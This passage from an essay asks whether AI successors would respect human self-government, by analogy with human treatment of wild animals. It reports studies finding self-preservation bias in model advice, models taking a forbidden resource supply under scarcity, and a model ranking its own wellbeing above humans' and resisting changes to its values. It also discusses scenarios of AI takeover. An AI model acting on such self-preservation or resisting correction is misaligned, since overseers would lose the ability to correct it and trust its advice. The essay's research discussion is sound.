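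Tighter rules cause other failures. If humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain a fungus to them. If humans may act only in ways that ants recognise, they can turn an infected ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood modern physics. It decides to send some of them off at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed.

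In the memoir closest to a self-governing reserve, the Ant Hill is sacred. Humans may not alter it or move the ants off Earth, but they may do anything else, and they spread across the galaxy to keep the ants safe. Conitzer thinks some people might accept this arrangement, but he wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets themselves, even in slightly different hills. A human reserve could go wrong in the same way if the treaty fixed human life as it was when the treaty was signed. To avoid this, humans would need to keep the power to change the terms.

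A reserve requires less of AI successors than the ants ask of humans in most of the memoirs. To leave a valley alone, an AI has to know where the valley is, but not what its people would want if they understood everything. But spillovers bring back Conitzer's problem. Ants might manage to forbid floods and anteaters, but not a pesticide. Similarly, the people who made the Two Row Wampum could not have written a clause about carbon dioxide. Humans would therefore do better to limit results they could measure, such as air temperature or the number of people falling ill, than to list forbidden methods. Even this would fail if AI successors could harm them in ways no human measurement would detect.

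Unlike the ants in Conitzer's story, humans can also know that there are things they do not understand. They could write a clause forbidding anything within the reserve that nobody had explained to them. The clause would keep out the equivalent of anteater farms, but also any medicine too strange to explain.

Conitzer acknowledges that the gap might turn out to be smaller, with AI staying close enough to human understanding that people could contribute usefully to decisions after a lot of study and help. He doubts this, noting that people still struggle to grasp quantum physics intuitively after a century. AI might instead be vastly better at some things and worse at others, or it might lack any experience of what being human is like. In that last case, human testimony would keep some of its value however clever the AI became, because the AI would still have reason to ask people how things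 seemed to them. His discussion also assumes that people's brains stay roughly as they are.

### Resistance

If treaties fail and nobody listens, the weak can still resist, and the philosopher Paola Cavalieri, in *Politics with Animals*, thinks animals already take part in politics this way. She doubts that humans and farm animals can share decisions while industrial farming continues, citing a 26-storey building in China designed to slaughter a million pigs a year. She therefore draws on the French philosopher Jacques Rancière, for whom politics can consist of conflict in which those who have been wronged expose the wrong and refuse to accept the existing order.

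According to Cavalieri, animals resist when newly confined cows hold back milk for their calves, pigeons refuse to leave a city, or captive orcas drown their trainers. She also counts as resistance the attacks by Ratón, a Spanish bull that fatally gored people after years of being forced to perform at festivals. She accepts that such acts rarely threaten the powerful directly, but they can reveal oppression and win over people who had not taken sides. Humans can act politically with animals by sheltering runaways, going to court and defending the animals' acts in public.

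A cow that holds back her milk may be protesting, though distress alone could explain it. A human strike would clearly be a protest, but it would work only if the other side needed what the strikers withheld. Farmers need milk from their cows, whereas a hogfish has nothing to withhold. If AI successors no longer needed human work, humans would be in a position closer to the hogfish's and would have to rely on winning sympathy. Animals have had sympathisers among humans, the dominant group, so humans would need some AI successors on their side.

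Resistance also depends on gaps in enforcement. Pigeons survive in cities partly because nobody can catch them all. Kolt warns that AI could make it possible to detect and punish even the smallest offence, which would leave no room for civil disobedience against unjust laws. Violent resistance could make matters worse. Cavalieri notes that when sharks and bears attack humans, people call them monsters and hunt them down. AI successors might treat human saboteurs the same way and cite them as a reason to end self-government.

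Bauböck finds Cavalieri's view understandable but unproductive. He argues that because humans are so powerful, animals' lives will improve only if supporters of change win democratic majorities, which they won't do by setting the interests of animals against those of people. Cavalieri could answer that runaways and rebels are often the first to make voters care. If AI were dominant, the voters might all be AI successors. Humans would then have only persuasion and protest, which might work better together than separately.

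Humans could try to protect some forms of resistance before they needed them. A treaty could let human courts shelter people who broke AI-made laws, and it could forbid ending self-government because of protests. AI successors could break these terms as easily as any others, but they would find it harder to present the breach as ordinary law enforcement.

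## Whether an AI would have reason to comply

A treaty protects humans only if AI successors have some reason to keep it. Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory offers them a moral reason, but they would act on it only if they cared about moral reasons. Comparisons with animals often confuse what AI successors ought to do, which the theory addresses, with what they would do.

One common version of the analogy is that humans have treated animals badly, so AI will treat humans badly. Even if this forecast came true, it would not show that AI successors were entitled to behave that way. Another version is that humans owe wolves self-government, so a wise AI would grant it to humans. This infers a forecast from a duty. Someone who reasoned this way in 1900 might have expected whaling to end because whales had a right to life, but whalers killed nearly three million whales over the next century.

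The theory could still influence events if AI successors came to accept it, or if the people who build AI drew on it when deciding how AI should treat weaker parties. To judge how likely either is, we need evidence about how strong parties behave and how people shape AI, which the theory doesn't provide.

### The human record

The closest thing to evidence about how a dominant species treats others is how humans have treated wild animals. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) found that monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022. WWF also says that species are now disappearing at least 100 times as fast as they did before humans.

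The 73% figure is an average of proportional changes across 35,803 populations. As Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, it does not mean that 73% of animals have gone or that 73% of species are in decline. Of the populations, 50% were shrinking, 43% were growing and 7% were stable. The index uses a geometric mean, which gives steep falls a lot of weight. Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 10 while another grows from 100 to 190. The total is still 200, but the geometric mean of 0.1 and 1.9 is about 0.44, so the index would show a 56% decline.

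The index also measures animal numbers regardless of who controls the animals' lives. If rangers fed a herd of deer, culled it every autumn and chose where it grazed, the herd could still grow every year and raise the index. The figures are therefore evidence about habitat loss and killing, but provide little evidence about alien rule.

Protected areas are the closest humans have come to setting aside territory for animals. In 2022 governments adopted a target of conserving 30% of land and sea by 2030. Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Assessment* puts the protected share of land at 19.6%. Neves (2026), in *Mundo está mais perto da meta de proteger 30% das terras*, reports a higher estimate of 26.8% but notes that protection is concentrated in certain ecosystems. Part of the difference may come from land that official counts miss. Cornwall (2026), in *We’re way closer to protecting 30% of the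 planet than we knew*, describes overlooked sites such as sacred places and watershed reserves, and warns that the world may reach its target without protecting the right places.

The sea is further behind. O'Donnell and Pike report in *30×30 is within reach* that governments have designated 10% of the ocean, but only about 3.5% is likely to have effective protection. Trawlers still drag nets along the seabed in many areas that count towards the target.

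Even a well-run park falls short of what Donaldson and Kymlicka want, because the government that created it can shrink it, reopen it to mining or manage the animals as it likes. Governments have mostly not acted on *Zoopolis* since it was published in 2011.

This record is discouraging, but it is weaker evidence about AI successors than it first appears. Most people have never heard the argument for wild-animal sovereignty, and many who have heard it reject it, so the record does not show how a strong party would behave if the argument persuaded it.

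In another respect the record may be too encouraging. People argue for protecting nature partly on the grounds that they need it. WWF estimates that about half of the world's economic output, some US$58 trillion in 2023, comes from work that depends on nature in some way. AI successors that needed nothing from humans would not have this motive, so humans could expect less protection than wetlands get now.

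### A preserved but altered humanity

Some people hope that AI successors would look after humans as conservationists look after pandas. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two arguments against this hope. The main one is that an AI would probably end up with strange desires of its own, and that the human wish to preserve nature depends too much on accidents of human history for us to expect it in an AI.

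The second argument applies even if an AI somehow acquires such a wish. People conserve species selectively, because their other tastes affect what they want to save. They campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out in obscurity. Many people would be glad to see malaria mosquitoes go extinct. People might also alter some of the species they kept. Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way through the flesh. With good enough technology, people might make the larvae release an anaesthetic or have the flies lay their eggs in plants.

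An AI's wish to preserve humans would presumably be mixed with other desires in the same way. It might find some human states of mind as repellent as people find the screwworm's feeding, and breed humans incapable of loneliness, or of music. Humanity would then survive in a form that living people had not chosen.

People have already gone further than editing the screwworm. In the twentieth century the United States eradicated the fly from its territory by releasing vast numbers of sterile males, mainly to protect cattle. This supports the point that people decide which species to keep based on other interests. The uneven spread of protected areas also fits the argument, although governments may simply have protected the land that was cheapest to set aside.

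The argument shows that an AI might preserve humanity but alter it, but not how likely this is. Human tastes are mixed, yet most people who love pandas do not want to redesign them. A reply in keeping with the page would be that people have never had the technology to redesign nature freely, so nobody knows what they would do with it.

Someone who conserves bears only because they like them could breed smaller, friendlier ones and still have bears to enjoy, but respecting bears' right to govern themselves and live in their own way rules this out. Humans would therefore be safer with AI successors that respected them than with ones that were fond of them, though humans would still depend on a benevolent power's restraint. But the main argument, about strange desires, casts as much doubt on AIs respecting humans as on their being fond of them.

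### Reasons for expecting better

People train AI on a written record that includes centuries of moral argument about slaves, infants, conquered peoples and animals, whereas wolves gave humans nothing like it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that human values are too complex and tacit to write down as a formula, but that language models absorb the values implicit in human writing. If so, AI successors might start much closer to human morality than humans ever were to what wolves want.

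But the written record also contains defences of conquest and many texts that treat animals as food. An AI could learn from it that people condemn cruelty in general but make exceptions when the victims are useful to them. An AI could also explain a moral argument perfectly without acting on it, just as a historian can explain a religion without practising it.

The other reason for optimism is that AI successors would not need what humans need. Humans took land from wild animals mostly for food, and AI does not eat. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a more fundamental argument. Living things must keep taking in resources to survive, so evolution produced creatures that value survival and growth, often at the expense of others. The paper concludes that AI has no such drive because it does not maintain itself in this way.

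Experiments on current models make that conclusion doubtful. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 1,000 scenarios in which a model had to recommend keeping an AI system or replacing it. The model sometimes played the system already in use and sometimes the candidate to replace it. An unbiased model would give the same advice in both roles. Most instruction-tuned models reversed their advice to favour whichever system they were playing more than 40% of the time, and the bias was strongest when the two systems performed almost equally well. A model might argue for its assigned side without any concern for its own survival, but the effect on anyone relying on its advice would be the same.

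Scarcity can also affect how AI models behave. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested 11 models in survival simulations where they could share resources, take more than they needed or draw on a forbidden supply that humans depended on. Some models behaved ethically throughout and some exploited the others, but many behaved worse as resources ran short.

AI successors might never face such scarcity. They would need electricity, cooling and room for their machines, but Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy that they would lose little by leaving humans their share. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems spare weaker beings when doing so requires little sacrifice.

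### How current models weigh humans, animals and AIs

In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine language models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped and the model had to choose whether to drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually used two units. The tractors had fuel to spare. Hitting a rock used ten units, and the models almost never did so, which suggests that they understood the controls and how much fuel each choice would use.

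In one version, the instructions said that the crew's score would depend partly on whether each driver behaved as a moral agent, but they did not mention animals. The other version left out the line about moral agents.

| Model | Share of encounters in which it drove over the animal, with the moral instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
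| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% with the instruction, but its other run was not comparable. The moral instruction made a very large difference to the first six models in the table, the ones that reason before answering, and hardly any to the other two. Its effect was also fragile, since adding four lines about how the tractor worked, none of them about animals, raised Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini's from about 4% to 39%. Some models drove over animals even when going around them was free.

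All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models partly treated farm animals as somebody's property. If AI successors did the same, humans who belonged to no AI would be worse off than humans who belonged to one, which is the opposite of what Donaldson and Kymlicka would want.

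The models may have treated the harvest as a game, and many kind people run over pigs in video games. Some models did call it a game in their reasoning, but this did not predict which ones spared animals.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge remarks of the kind people make about eating, hunting or wearing animals. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 1,003 such remarks and checked them by hand. On average, the models recognised 86% of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% to be wrong. The models condemned fur most often and meat least often, much as people in Western countries do.

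Jotautaitė and colleagues then gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had already put to people. When two boats were sinking, the models nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than American adults or children showed. But the result changed when the models had to choose between a human and a chimpanzee with a deadly illness and were told how intelligent each was. If the two were equally intelligent, every model was indifferent. If the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five models leaned towards saving it and the other two were indifferent. People favoured the human in every case.

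Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. An AI that judged this way would protect humans only while they were the most capable party, and would save one more capable AI successor over one human. The evidence that the models judge this way is thin, because the dilemmas drew attention to intelligence and the models might have given weight to anything they were told about. Choosing whom to rescue is also different from choosing whom to conquer, since a doctor can give the only dose of a drug to the younger of two patients without thinking she is entitled to take the older one's house.

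*Utility Engineering* compares humans and AIs directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes giving models many forced choices between pairs of outcomes and fitting a curve to the answers, so that the value of N units of something is

U(N) = a ln N + b

where a and b depend on what is being valued. Setting two such curves equal gives an exchange rate, such as how many people's wellbeing the model would trade for one AI's. GPT-4o put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. More encouragingly, they tended to be strongly averse to gaining power by force.

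These exchange rates depend heavily on forcing the model to choose. When other researchers allowed GPT-4o to give a neutral answer, it consistently valued human lives equally across countries, although the original method had found large differences. The comparisons between humans and AIs came from the same kind of question, so they deserve the same doubt.

These studies provide little evidence about AI successors. They tested systems far weaker than any that could rule humans, and one line of instructions could move the results from one extreme to the other. More capable models were not reliably kinder to animals or harsher, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Developers also work much harder at making models protect humans than at making them protect opossums, so a model that drives over an opossum might stop for a child. Even concern for animals does not seem to be one stable trait. *Your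 AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests whether models avoid harming animals when they book trips. Of the four models that took both this test and the harvest test, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in one and last in the other.

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* proposes testing how an AI treats weaker agents, such as how a household robot treats a toy robot that keeps breaking down. The proposal has produced no results so far, and passing would not reassure humans, because an AI must score high on controlling the weaker agent, using it for its own ends and preserving itself, while showing only limited care. The test would therefore identify an AI that behaves like a dominant species, when humans would want to know whether it behaves better than one.

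### Whether kindness to animals would help humans

If AI learns from people, people might improve their own prospects by treating animals better now. The idea is attractive because it gives selfish people a reason to behave well. It might work through training data, precedent or consistency.

Only the effect of training data has experimental support. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a few thousand invented documents that linked compassion for animals with good results and with being a helpful AI. The model scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and compassionate answers. The documents never mentioned humans, yet a model trained on such documents also showed more compassion for humans than one trained on documents about urban density.

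The finding is interesting but falls well short of establishing the claim. It comes from one small model, and the test of compassion for humans had only 15 questions. After Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the model 5,000 examples of ordinary training, the gain on the animal test largely faded, and the two versions scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The gain in compassion for humans survived some further training, but the documents repeated phrases about welfare and sentient beings, and a model that had picked up this vocabulary might sound more compassionate about anyone.

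The larger problem is that the experiment changed the text given to the model, not how animals were treated. If such documents work, a developer could write them while every slaughterhouse stayed open. Better treatment would help only by changing what people write, and the effect might be small. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports that moral language, confident assertion and emotional words moved a very small model towards concern for animals, whereas concrete description and cautious wording moved it the other way. A plain report that a country had closed its factory farms might then do less than an angry essay about one that had not. But the models that condemned fur more than meat seem to have picked up Western habits from somewhere, and a society that changed its habits would probably produce different text over time.

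The argument from precedent holds that if the strong spare the weak now, later strong parties may do the same. Chakrabarti (2025) develops a related idea in an open letter to future AI systems, which he hopes will end up in their training data. He argues that an AI powerful enough to replace humans may one day create systems it cannot control, for instance because they are too far away. By sparing its creators, it could help establish a norm that its creations would follow. He admits that humans have not always treated weaker life well. His reply, which he calls inadequate, is that humanity is a work in progress.

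This gives an AI a reason of self-interest to spare humans, but the norm covers only the treatment of creators. Wolves did not create humans, so how humans treat wolves neither follows nor breaks it. It would matter for a broader norm that the strong should spare the weak. Even then, a precedent has force only where others expect people to follow it and respond when they don't, as higher courts do when judges ignore precedent. AI successors with nobody above them could treat the human example as history that doesn't bind them, and there is no evidence that any AI would do otherwise.

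Hypocrisy affects who may complain about a wrong, but it doesn't make the wrong acceptable. It is still wrong to steal from a thief. The argument from consistency, that humans who farm pigs cannot decently complain when AI successors farm humans, therefore doesn't justify farming humans, though it has some force between people, who do resent hypocrites. Billions of people, including every infant, have also never decided how anyone should treat animals. An AI that understood the moral argument well enough to notice human hypocrisy should understand this too, and an AI that didn't care about morality wouldn't care about hypocrisy either.

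Consistency might matter more while AI is still learning. A system that absorbs human values will learn that people claim inviolable rights for the weakest humans but deny them to animals with similar abilities. It could resolve the conflict by extending the rights to animals or by concluding that weakness was never a good reason to protect anyone. The second conclusion would be harder to draw from people's example if they had already extended the rights. No experiment has tested this, but researchers could begin by training models on records of societies that differ in how they treat animals and asking how those models would treat weaker humans.

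People who treated animals better only to impress AI successors would also be setting an example of the strong respecting the weak out of fear of somebody stronger, and AI successors might have nobody to fear. For Donaldson and Kymlicka, people should leave the hogfish its reef because the hogfish has a claim to it, and that reason would apply to AI successors too.
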